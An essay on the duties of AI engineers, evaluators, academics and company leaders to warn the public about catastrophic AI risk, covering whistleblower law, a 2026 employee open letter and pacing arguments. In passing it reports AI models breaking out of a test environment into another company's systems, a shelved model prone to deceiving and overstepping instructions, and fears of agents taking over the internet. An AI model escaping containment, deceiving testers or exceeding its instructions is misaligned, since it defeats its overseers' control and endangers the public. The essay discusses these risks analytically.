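Everyone has a duty not to mislead people, but researchers can break it without lying. In 2025 people inside and outside AI companies argued online about whether safety researchers should take a public stance against the race to build superintelligence. One of them, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, admitted that anyone who took a recent podcast interview as the researcher's full opinion might draw some wrong conclusions. The researcher had said only true things, but had avoided some subjects and treated others carefully. The researcher thought audiences should expect this from anyone who represents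 a large company.

That is reasonable to expect from a bank's spokesman. But people listen to a safety researcher partly to find out how worried they should be, and an hour of cheerful talk about technical progress suggests that they needn't worry much. A critic in the same debate proposed that researchers mention in passing, at the start or end of an interview, that the whole situation is reckless. A researcher who believes that, but whose company won't allow them to say it even briefly, can decline the interview. Declining is a very small sacrifice for an ordinary researcher, so the duty not to mislead is enough to require it.

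Candour requires slightly more. If a neighbour asks the engineer whether AI could kill everyone, he should say he thinks there is about a one in ten chance. The evaluator has a harder time if a neighbour asks what her tests found. She can honestly reply that she isn't free to discuss them, even if that makes the neighbour suspicious, but she can't say they went well. The professor has no secrets to protect, and journalists often ask for her opinion, so answering them honestly will mean warning the public fairly often.

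### What speaking can cost

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, but other cases are less reassuring. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that in January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either. That uncertainty may be enough to keep some of them quiet.

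Losing a job at one of these companies is unusually expensive because so much of the pay is in shares. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in shares, and someone who leaves normally loses whatever hasn't vested. But if the training engineer can still earn $300,000 a year writing software for a bank, he could lose a great deal of money by being dismissed and still not be poor.

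Dismissal is much worse for researchers who would also lose their visas. Many researchers at American AI companies can stay in the country only while an employer sponsors them, so being fired could uproot a whole family. A researcher on an H-1B work visa therefore risks far more than a citizen does by making the same public statement, and can reasonably expect a colleague who is a citizen to speak first.

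Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In March 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage people from reporting problems even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know this. The engineer could reduce this worry by paying a lawyer for an hour to read his agreement. Until he has done that, the agreement is a weak reason for staying silent for years.

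### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws reduce some of these costs, but mostly for people who tell officials rather than the public.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. According to the text on FindLaw, these employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on the company's response. If an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's decision to retaliate, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

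California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which covers the evaluator but probably not the engineer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that courts may have to decide how broadly to read this definition, but even a broad reading might not include someone who only makes models more capable. California does protect every employee who reports a breach of the law to the government, but the danger the engineer fears doesn't involve one. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, but a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

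From 2 August 2026, the European Union's protection against retaliation covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The rules cover contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to apply them. The rules also protect people who go public if official channels have failed, or if they have good reason to think a breach puts the public in imminent danger. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that the protection only covers people whose contracts fall under EU law, so an evaluator in San Francisco can't rely on it. It also doesn't cover a researcher in Paris who fears that AI could cause human extinction but doesn't know of any breach.

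The United States has no federal law of this kind. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in late August. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Grassley's bill would protect employees and contractors who tell officials about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law. It has no provision for people who go public, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add one for cases where official channels have failed or would be futile or too slow.

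The evaluator is therefore much safer telling California's attorney general about her test results than telling a newspaper. This gives her another reason to try officials first and less of an excuse for telling nobody.

### Signing with a thousand others

Researchers can also make speaking out safer by doing it together. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) stresses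 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a rough count made on the day of publication and quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Willison gives a later total of 1,324 signatures.

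Large numbers protect the people who sign. Suppose an angry company would dismiss five signatories at random. With ten signatories, each would have a 1 in 2 chance of losing their job, while with 500 the chance would be 1 in 100. A company would probably also find it harder to dismiss anyone, because it could no longer claim that it had one eccentric employee. Organisers can lower the risk for the first few people by promising to publish nothing until several hundred have signed.

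In this case the risk was already low. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so their employees were hardly defying their bosses by signing. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories remained anonymous, according to a saved copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have worried more about strangers or future employers than about their current employer.

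When signing is this easy, the duty of easy rescue is enough to oblige the engineer and the evaluator to sign, as long as they agree with the statement and think it might help. The professor couldn't sign because she doesn't work for an AI company, but the same reasoning applies to letters she can sign.

### Is a mild letter enough?

The statement doesn't mention extinction, and it opens with the observation that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the statement was far too soft. He pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is more like 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, someone would close it at once,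 and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the bridge's effect on commutes.

He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". The signatories might have meant machines that replace humanity, while readers could easily think of models that sometimes break into other companies' computers.

Mowshowitz agrees that the statement is softer than the situation deserves, but defends the wording. A blunter statement would have had fewer signatures, and he thinks this one was about as blunt as it could be with so many senior signatories. People who disagreed about how dangerous AI is could still agree that governments should prepare to slow it down. This is a good defence of the statement as campaigning, and if the statement leads to a working treaty, it could save more lives than franker admissions would.

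This defence is weaker for an engineer who signs the letter and then considers his duty done. He thinks there is a one in ten chance that most of humanity will die within a decade, and nobody could learn that from the letter. Readers might even take it as the most that 1,300 insiders were prepared to say, and conclude that they are only moderately concerned. Signing was useful, but he still hasn't warned anybody of the danger as he sees it.

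He could have done so with very little extra effort, because signatories were free to add a comment, and seventy of the first 1,134 did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, feared that no nation would win such a race and that "we will all lose together". The engineer may have signed a mild letter because a strong one would attract too few signatures, but that reason doesn't apply to his own comment, which nobody else would have to agree to.

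### Speaking alone when colleagues won't

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy defends the fair-share view of helping others, under which each person must sacrifice only as much as they would have to if everybody did their part.

This gives the engineer a surprisingly good argument for refusing to risk his job. If everyone at his company who feared a catastrophe said so on the same day, each would lose only an evening, and the company could hardly dismiss them all. If he speaks alone, he may lose his job, largely because his colleagues are silent. On Murphy's view, he may refuse that risk, but he still owes the public an evening of his time.

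A familiar objection to Murphy involves two children drowning in front of two bystanders. If one bystander walks away, it seems monstrous for the other to save one child and leave the second because he has done his share. Even if Murphy is right about helping strangers, his limit doesn't apply to people who created the danger. If two men had been pushing the piano across the footbridge and one of them ran off, the other would still have to put up the warning sign himself.

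The engineer's remedial duty can therefore require him to speak alone, even if he suffers for it. It seems reasonable to expect someone who knowingly adds to a danger this large to accept a hostile manager or a missed promotion. It may be reasonable to expect him to accept losing his job too, since he could find another. But he has to make these sacrifices only if there is no less harmful way for him to get a clear warning to the people he is endangering. Since colleagues have already given clear warnings, he can usually do enough by agreeing with them publicly and in plain words.

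The evaluator may have no less risky way to warn the public. Suppose she has told her superiors and the attorney general about her results, nobody has acted, and the release is next week. Going to the press could end her career, and SB 53 wouldn't protect her. If she has a duty only because she knows something that others don't, it is close to a duty of easy rescue and probably doesn't require her to risk her career. Her duty requires considerably more if the company is citing her tests to reassure people, because she is then contributing, through her work, to misleading the public about a threat to their lives. Before going to the press alone, she should ask the teammates who saw the same results to join her.

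The grounds for a special duty are weak in the professor's case, but it is easiest to show that she should speak out on her own, because she would lose so little by doing so.

### Can quiet work inside replace a warning?

Some safety researchers think they can do more good by staying on good terms with their employers. The main disagreement in the 2025 debate was over whether they are right.

Those who wanted researchers to speak out argued that politicians were unsure whether the danger was real, partly because they looked for a signal from people inside the companies and didn't see one. Staff often said AI was risky, but hardly any said they wished everyone, including their own employer, would stop. One critic guessed that even a dozen respected people at a single company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

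The Google DeepMind researcher was sceptical because a ban seemed politically unrealistic and a few less famous employees would add little when people as eminent as Hinton had already raised the alarm. The researcher would have been shocked if more than 50 staff across all the companies had been willing to call for a halt. Executives who noticed the statements might see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them about more important decisions. The researcher thought an internal memo would carry less risk and might persuade more of the right people.

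A former OpenAI employee also once favoured working quietly but later came to favour speaking out. While at OpenAI, they felt vaguely afraid to speak publicly, even when they hardly cared about keeping their job. They suggested that researchers look for things to say that no decent company could fire them for. If the company fired them anyway, everyone would learn something about it.

The people calling for a public stance mostly wanted researchers to support a halt, which is campaigning. Someone who thinks a ban would do harm has no duty to call for one, and several of the company staff in the debate opposed a ban. But a researcher who opposes a ban can still say how likely a catastrophe is, so doubts about whether a ban is realistic don't justify silence about the danger.

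The worry about losing influence is more serious. If the evaluator can get a dangerous release delayed by arguing with her managers, and would lose that ability by writing an article, the public is better off without the article. But people easily overestimate their own influence, and they can always save it for a more important decision they expect later. A researcher who stays quiet for this reason should be able to name something their influence has already changed. It would also help to write down now what would make them speak, and to give the note to a friend outside the company.

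Later events don't settle the argument. More than 1,300 people signed the July 2026 letter, but it was much milder than the statements under debate. Hubinger's case is evidence against the fear of being fired, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's executives now listen to him less.

None of this helps the engineer much, because he neither removes the danger nor warns anyone about it by making models more capable, however carefully he does so. If he moved to a safety team, he might reasonably count that towards his general duty to help, but he would still have a remedial duty to warn.

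### Resigning in order to speak

Bengio asks researchers to do more than warn the public. In his October letter, he tells those who truly put safety first that it is time to leave the frontier companies. He complains that safety work there sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company has to win the race because the others would behave worse, since he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely. His own organisation, LawZero, is short of "time, and people like you". He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to leave, but he also makes leaving easier for anyone he would hire.

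But leaving is separate from warning, and Coxon's original appeal to his colleagues asked for less than Bengio's did. He suggested that they take "this moment to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and people can do that while keeping their jobs.

A resignation makes a warning more believable because it shows that the person is willing to give something up. That is a reason to admire people who resign, but it would justify requiring resignation only if the public would otherwise ignore the warning. That claim is hard to maintain after Hubinger and Marks spoke from inside Anthropic.

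Resigning becomes a duty when someone can keep a job only by deceiving people. If the engineer's managers told him to assure visiting legislators that the risk was negligible, he would have to refuse, and to leave if they insisted. If the company only forbids interviews, he might still be able to sign a letter anonymously or talk privately to a legislator, and he should try that before giving up his salary.

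Another reason for the evaluator to stay is that if she left, she would never see the next model's results, and her replacement might be less stubborn. If she is willing to lose her job over a warning, she should usually give the warning and let the company decide whether to fire her. She could also challenge a dismissal in court, especially if she had gone to the attorney general first.

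## Do the leaders of AI companies owe the public more?

The evaluator might have to risk her career to tell the public what her tests found, but the chief executive could publish the same result immediately without breaking a promise to anyone.

Unlike his staff, the leader of an AI company can ask to see any test result in the company, and he decides, within limits set by his board, when to release a model. He has also gained far more than an engineer has, and would never need another salary if he lost his job.

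A chief executive doesn't always know more than his staff. Managers tend to soften bad news as they pass it up, so an evaluator's result may reach him as one reassuring line in a summary. That would excuse his silence only if he had made a real effort to find out the full result. He chose the managers who report to him, and if they have learned not to bring him bad news, he is partly responsible.

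A chief executive also controls how risky it is for other people to speak. He can release staff from confidentiality agreements and promise not to punish anyone who criticises the company, as Altman did in part when OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms. Unlike an engineer, who owes the public only his own warning, the chief executive must also avoid making it harder for engineers to give theirs.

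### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), the political theorist Iris Marion Young asked who should do something about clothing factories where people work long hours for very little pay. Millions of people take part in the clothing trade, from factory owners to teenagers buying T-shirts, and most of them intend no harm. Young thought they all share a responsibility to change it, but that some should do more than others. She proposed four measures:

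- *Power* is influence over the process that produces the harm. A large clothing brand has more of it than a shopper, and the chief executive has far more than the engineer.
- *Privilege* means benefiting from the process. Young thought that people who benefit can usually also afford to change what they do. This again points to the chief executive, and to a lesser extent the engineer.
- *Interest* means having something to gain from change. Young included the factory workers themselves, who know most about what is wrong. Everybody has an interest in not being killed by AI, so this measure doesn't separate the four invented people. But members of the public can act on their interest only if they know about the danger.
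- *Collective ability* means belonging to a group that can already act together, such as a trade union. The engineer has hundreds of worried colleagues. The chief executive runs a whole organisation and could telephone the handful of people who run its rivals, though competition law may limit what they can agree.

Young's measures don't show that anyone owes a warning specifically. She thought people should meet this kind of responsibility by joining others to change the system. The engineer has little power, so speaking up is one of the more useful things he can do. The chief executive has so much power that a warning may be only a small part of what he owes.

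### Where experts place responsibility

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Companies that develop general-purpose AI got a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. The experts considered members of the public among the most vulnerable, but the public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks.

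The wording of the question partly explains this result. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so an expert could give developers a high score just for having the skills to fix a problem. The experts were also rating organisations rather than people, and judging who should reduce each risk rather than who should tell the public about it.

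A company can act only through people, so its obligations fall on those who decide what it does. They include the chief executive and the board, but not the engineer.

### Legal duties that come with rank

American courts sometimes take the same step. In late 1971 inspectors found evidence of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They wrote to its president, John Park, in Philadelphia. Park consulted the company's legal vice-president, who told him the manager in Baltimore was dealing with it. The inspectors came back in March 1972 and found rodents still contaminating the food. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250.

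The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, executives can be guilty of this kind of offence if their position gave them the authority to prevent or correct it and they failed to, even if they meant no harm and took no direct part in it. They have a defence if they were powerless to prevent it.

The doctrine applies mainly to laws on food, drugs and other threats to public health, whereas California's SB 53 fines the company. But it fits the chief executive well as a moral principle. He can't excuse himself by saying that a manager was handling the evaluator's result, especially if he has seen managers mishandle such results before. Park also had a duty to get rid of the rodents, and a notice telling shoppers about them wouldn't have been enough.

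British ministers have proposed a duty that has more to do with telling the truth than with fixing problems. In September 2025 they introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the football stadium where a crush in 1989 led to the deaths of 97 people. The police had falsely blamed the fans. The bill set out a duty of candour for public authorities and officials dealing with inquiries and investigations, and required those in charge of an authority to take reasonable steps to make sure it complied.

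A similar law for AI companies would make a chief executive answer investigators frankly after something went wrong. That would help after a minor disaster, but after human extinction nobody would be left to investigate. Officials also owe candour because they use power on the public's behalf. A chief executive holds no public office, but if his decisions could kill most of humanity, he has a kind of power that people normally entrust only to governments, and it would be odd to expect less honesty from him than from a police chief.

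### How strongly each ground applies

The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each ground for a duty to warn applies to the four invented people.

| Ground | Training engineer | Evaluator | Professor | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can warn at small cost | Moderate: can safely sign with others | Moderate: the same, but publishing her results is risky | Strong: has tenure, and journalists call her | Strong: rich, and can get an interview the same day |
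| Privileged knowledge | Weak: mostly colleagues' private fears | Strong: unpublished test results | None | Strong: can see almost everything and release most of it |
| Helped to create the danger | Strong: knowingly improves the models | Weak, unless the company uses her tests to mislead people | Weak: didn't foresee it | Very strong: decides what to build and release |
| Profit | No duty by itself, but makes self-interested silence worse | The same, if she owns shares | None | No duty by itself, but he has the most money to protect |
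| Role | Weak, unless he has agreed to a professional code | Strong, but only about her tests and if the public relies on them | Weak: tenure gives her a reason to speak | Strong: people rely on what he says about the company |
| Public's right to know | Very weak | Strong, if the company hides her result and nobody senior will disclose it | None | Strong: he can make the company disclose what it owes |

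Adding up the entries in a column would be a mistake, because the chief executive's access to secret results and the public's right to hear about them rest on many of the same facts. Counting them as separate duties would exaggerate what he owes. But having several grounds makes his duty harder to escape. Even if he proved that his company was doing nothing wrong, he would still know things the public needs to know.

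The table has no row for rank because a job title doesn't create a duty to warn. A chief executive with no access to test results, no say over releases and no public voice would owe little more than the engineer. Whoever really ran the company would have the duty instead.

### What Altman and Amodei told the Security Council

Leaders of AI companies have warned people. On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon resigned, Altman addressed the UN Security Council in person and Amodei spoke by video. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

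*Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei named two main dangers: people misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons, and models advancing beyond their developers' ability to control them. He thought AI might match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, perhaps less. He asked governments to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman wanted international standards and "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents.

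These were real warnings, and the leaders gave them to people with the power to act. But "could be a risk" leaves the listener to guess how large the risk is. A foreign minister who didn't know of Amodei's 10 to 25 percent estimate might have assumed the risk was one in a thousand.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a similar point at the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. He said that the big companies leading AI development couldn't be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems, as Lederer (2023) reported in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*.

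Governments disagreed about what to do. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the leaders were admitting that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them", and that they were right. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said such worries were no reason to pause AI or create new global rules. So Altman and Amodei had warned the government with the most power over their companies, and it had refused to do what they asked. An ordinary researcher who got that answer would have few options left, but Altman and Amodei could still act through their companies.

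### Is it enough to warn people and carry on?

Suppose a ferry captain announces that the hull may give way and that somebody ought to regulate ferries, then steers further out to sea. The passengers are entitled to the warning, but they are stuck on a ferry that the captain could turn round.

The engineer's remedial duty was mostly to warn, because he couldn't remove the danger himself. A leader can't remove all of it either, but he can reduce it. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who on average put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5 percent if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at about 12 percent if they took practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that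 experts think the danger depends a good deal on choices that leaders and governments can still make.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that leaders who had signed a statement about the risk of extinction should "immediately shut down their data centres" and hand everything over to governments if they believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If the leaders thought the danger was far off, Lazar and colleagues argued, then other harms were more urgent. They suspected that most of the signatories did think it was far off.

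In 2023 a leader could accept the second half of that challenge without embarrassment, but doing so is harder for Amodei now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He explained that he hadn't wanted to slow down earlier because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Studying them would have been like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

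That answer is reasonable for 2023, but it makes the question about 2026 more pressing. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* reminded the same meeting that companies had said they would slow down if they could, and added, "They can." In his October letter, Bengio noted that the speeches by Altman and Amodei were very similar to his own, but complained that companies had given safety research a lower priority and pushed relentlessly towards AI that improves itself. He didn't think the leaders were acting as if they believed they had a choice.

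The complaint could mean that the leaders don't believe their own warnings, or that they do and still expose everyone to the danger. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doubts that Anthropic's call in June for a way to slow AI down was genuine. But leaders who keep building AI may still be sincere, like a smoker who tells his children that cigarettes kill. The second accusation is more serious, and to answer it the leaders need a good reason for continuing.

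### If one company stops, will a worse one lead?

Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause dangerous development, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who didn't think unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

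Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to a well-known puzzle. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better for itself by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The comparison may be too kind to the companies. Suppose there are two of them, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on what they do as follows:

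| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company races | 10% | 8% |
| Careful company slows down | 12% | 4% |

The numbers are invented, but they are chosen to reflect the companies' main point, that slowing down alone makes things worse. Suppose the chief executive of the careful company wants only to avoid a catastrophe. He should race if his rival races and slow down if his rival slows down. Because his best choice depends on what the rival will do, this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes one only if he would keep racing even against a rival that had slowed down, which would mean accepting a higher risk of catastrophe in order to win.

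A leader who cares mainly about safety therefore has good reason to promise publicly that he will slow down if named rivals do, and to let outsiders check that he keeps the promise. It may even be worth going first. If he slows down and the rival follows with probability *p*, the risk is:

12% × (1 − *p*) + 4% × *p*

This is lower than 10 percent whenever *p* is more than one in four, so the argument depends on how rivals would respond, which leaders can influence. With a dozen rivals in several countries, the chance that enough would follow is smaller, so the calculation doesn't show that any real company should stop.

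Amodei thinks competitors copy good behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He calls this a *race to the top*, and says it works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for others. If he is right, slowing down might persuade some rivals to follow, and Anthropic would keep some influence even if it lost the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic also makes others race by racing to stay in front.

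Amodei still thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that careful companies can build AI safely, that its benefits will be great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. But Bengio argues that no American company is ready to build AI safely, and that China isn't either. If he is right, it matters much less who builds it first, because a careful company that loses control of its AI could kill as many people as a careless one.

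### Slowing down without stopping

Even if stopping alone would be a mistake, a leader can do many things short of stopping. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI wasn't trapped in a race and had slowed down unilaterally before. Axios reports that he said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. Five days after his speech, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

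Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, explains that the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to overstep its instructions. He credits OpenAI for scrapping it, but doesn't think a private company should make that decision. That is fair, though until somebody else has the power to decide, OpenAI's leaders have to choose well.

The cancellation counts against Bengio's view that these leaders behave as if they had no choice, and against the claim that competition leaves them none. An executive in Park's position could escape conviction only by showing that he had been powerless, and someone who can cancel a release a few weeks before its planned date is not powerless.

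But one cancelled model doesn't show that a company is moving at a safe speed. ABC News points out that both companies had released new models in the week before the speeches. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, without waiting for other companies. His other steps depended on agreement between companies or governments, and he noted that some agreements would be legally difficult without government support.

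If a leader keeps developing AI on the grounds that only governments can slow everyone down, he has a stronger duty to warn governments, because his excuse depends on their acting. He should tell them how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, what evidence would make him stop, and what he would do if his rivals agreed to slow down. Anthropic's prospectus is much too vague to serve as that warning.

### Duties to shareholders

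A chief executive works for the company's owners, and a frightening interview could cost them billions. Bengio accepts that shareholders put real pressure on leaders.

But the shareholders can't authorise him to deceive the people he endangers, any more than they could authorise him to poison a river. American law also gives directors wide discretion to decide what is good for a company in the long run, and few companies would profit from a catastrophe. Anthropic's leaders have even more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects as well as those of its shareholders.

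Securities law is a more practical obstacle. While a company is preparing to sell shares, American rules limit what it can say in public, mainly to stop it from talking up the price. A chief executive might therefore have a good reason to turn down interviews for a few months, but could still put a frank warning in the prospectus, where investors are entitled to one.

The board might also dismiss him for slowing down and appoint somebody less careful. That is a reason to win over the board first and perhaps to compromise on how long to delay a release. It doesn't justify hiding the danger, because he would then be keeping his job by doing what the less careful successor would do. A founder who lost his company for refusing to release a dangerous model would also give the public a warning that was hard to ignore.

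### Are their warnings advertising?

In June, Amodei proposed that governments be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing or of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Lazar and colleagues warned in 2023 against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also be trusted as the firefighters.

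These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't cancel the duty. A restaurant owner who knows that a dish contains nuts has to tell customers with allergies, even if the notice also attracts people who like nuts. But the suspicions do affect how a leader should warn people. "Our model deceived the people testing it, and we don't know how to stop it" is a better warning than "Our technology is powerful enough to change the world," which could go straight into a sales brochure. When Amodei told the Security Council about the danger to humanity, he added almost immediately that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing such risks. That may be true, but it made his warning sound more like an advertisement.

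Leaders can also support their warnings with evidence that others can check. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood why many people suspected a marketing stunt, but that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of recent AI agents. Nobody can confirm a forecast of extinction in that way, so leaders who make one should explain their reasoning and say how much they stand to gain or lose.

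Legislators should get their rules from someone outside the companies, or at least have an outsider check them, though a proposal that serves a company's interests can still be a good idea. Karpf's main question is whether the industry should police itself at all. Clark suggested in 2023 that it shouldn't, when he said the companies couldn't be trusted to guarantee safety.

### Would people believe an engineer sooner?

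Altman and Amodei had been talking about the dangers of AI for years before Coxon, then almost unknown, drew an enormous audience overnight. Listeners may trust an employee more because he seems to have less to gain. If so, an interview with the chief executive does less good than his fame would suggest, which slightly weakens his duty of easy rescue.

It doesn't weaken the leader's remedial duty. He can let a colleague give the warning, but if it is true he has to confirm it, because his silence would let people dismiss it as one unhappy employee's opinion. Only he can credibly tell the public some things, such as what would make the company cancel a release.

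If the leader of an AI company doubts that anyone will believe him about an unreleased model, he can release the evaluator who tested it from her confidentiality agreement and let her publish the result under her own name.
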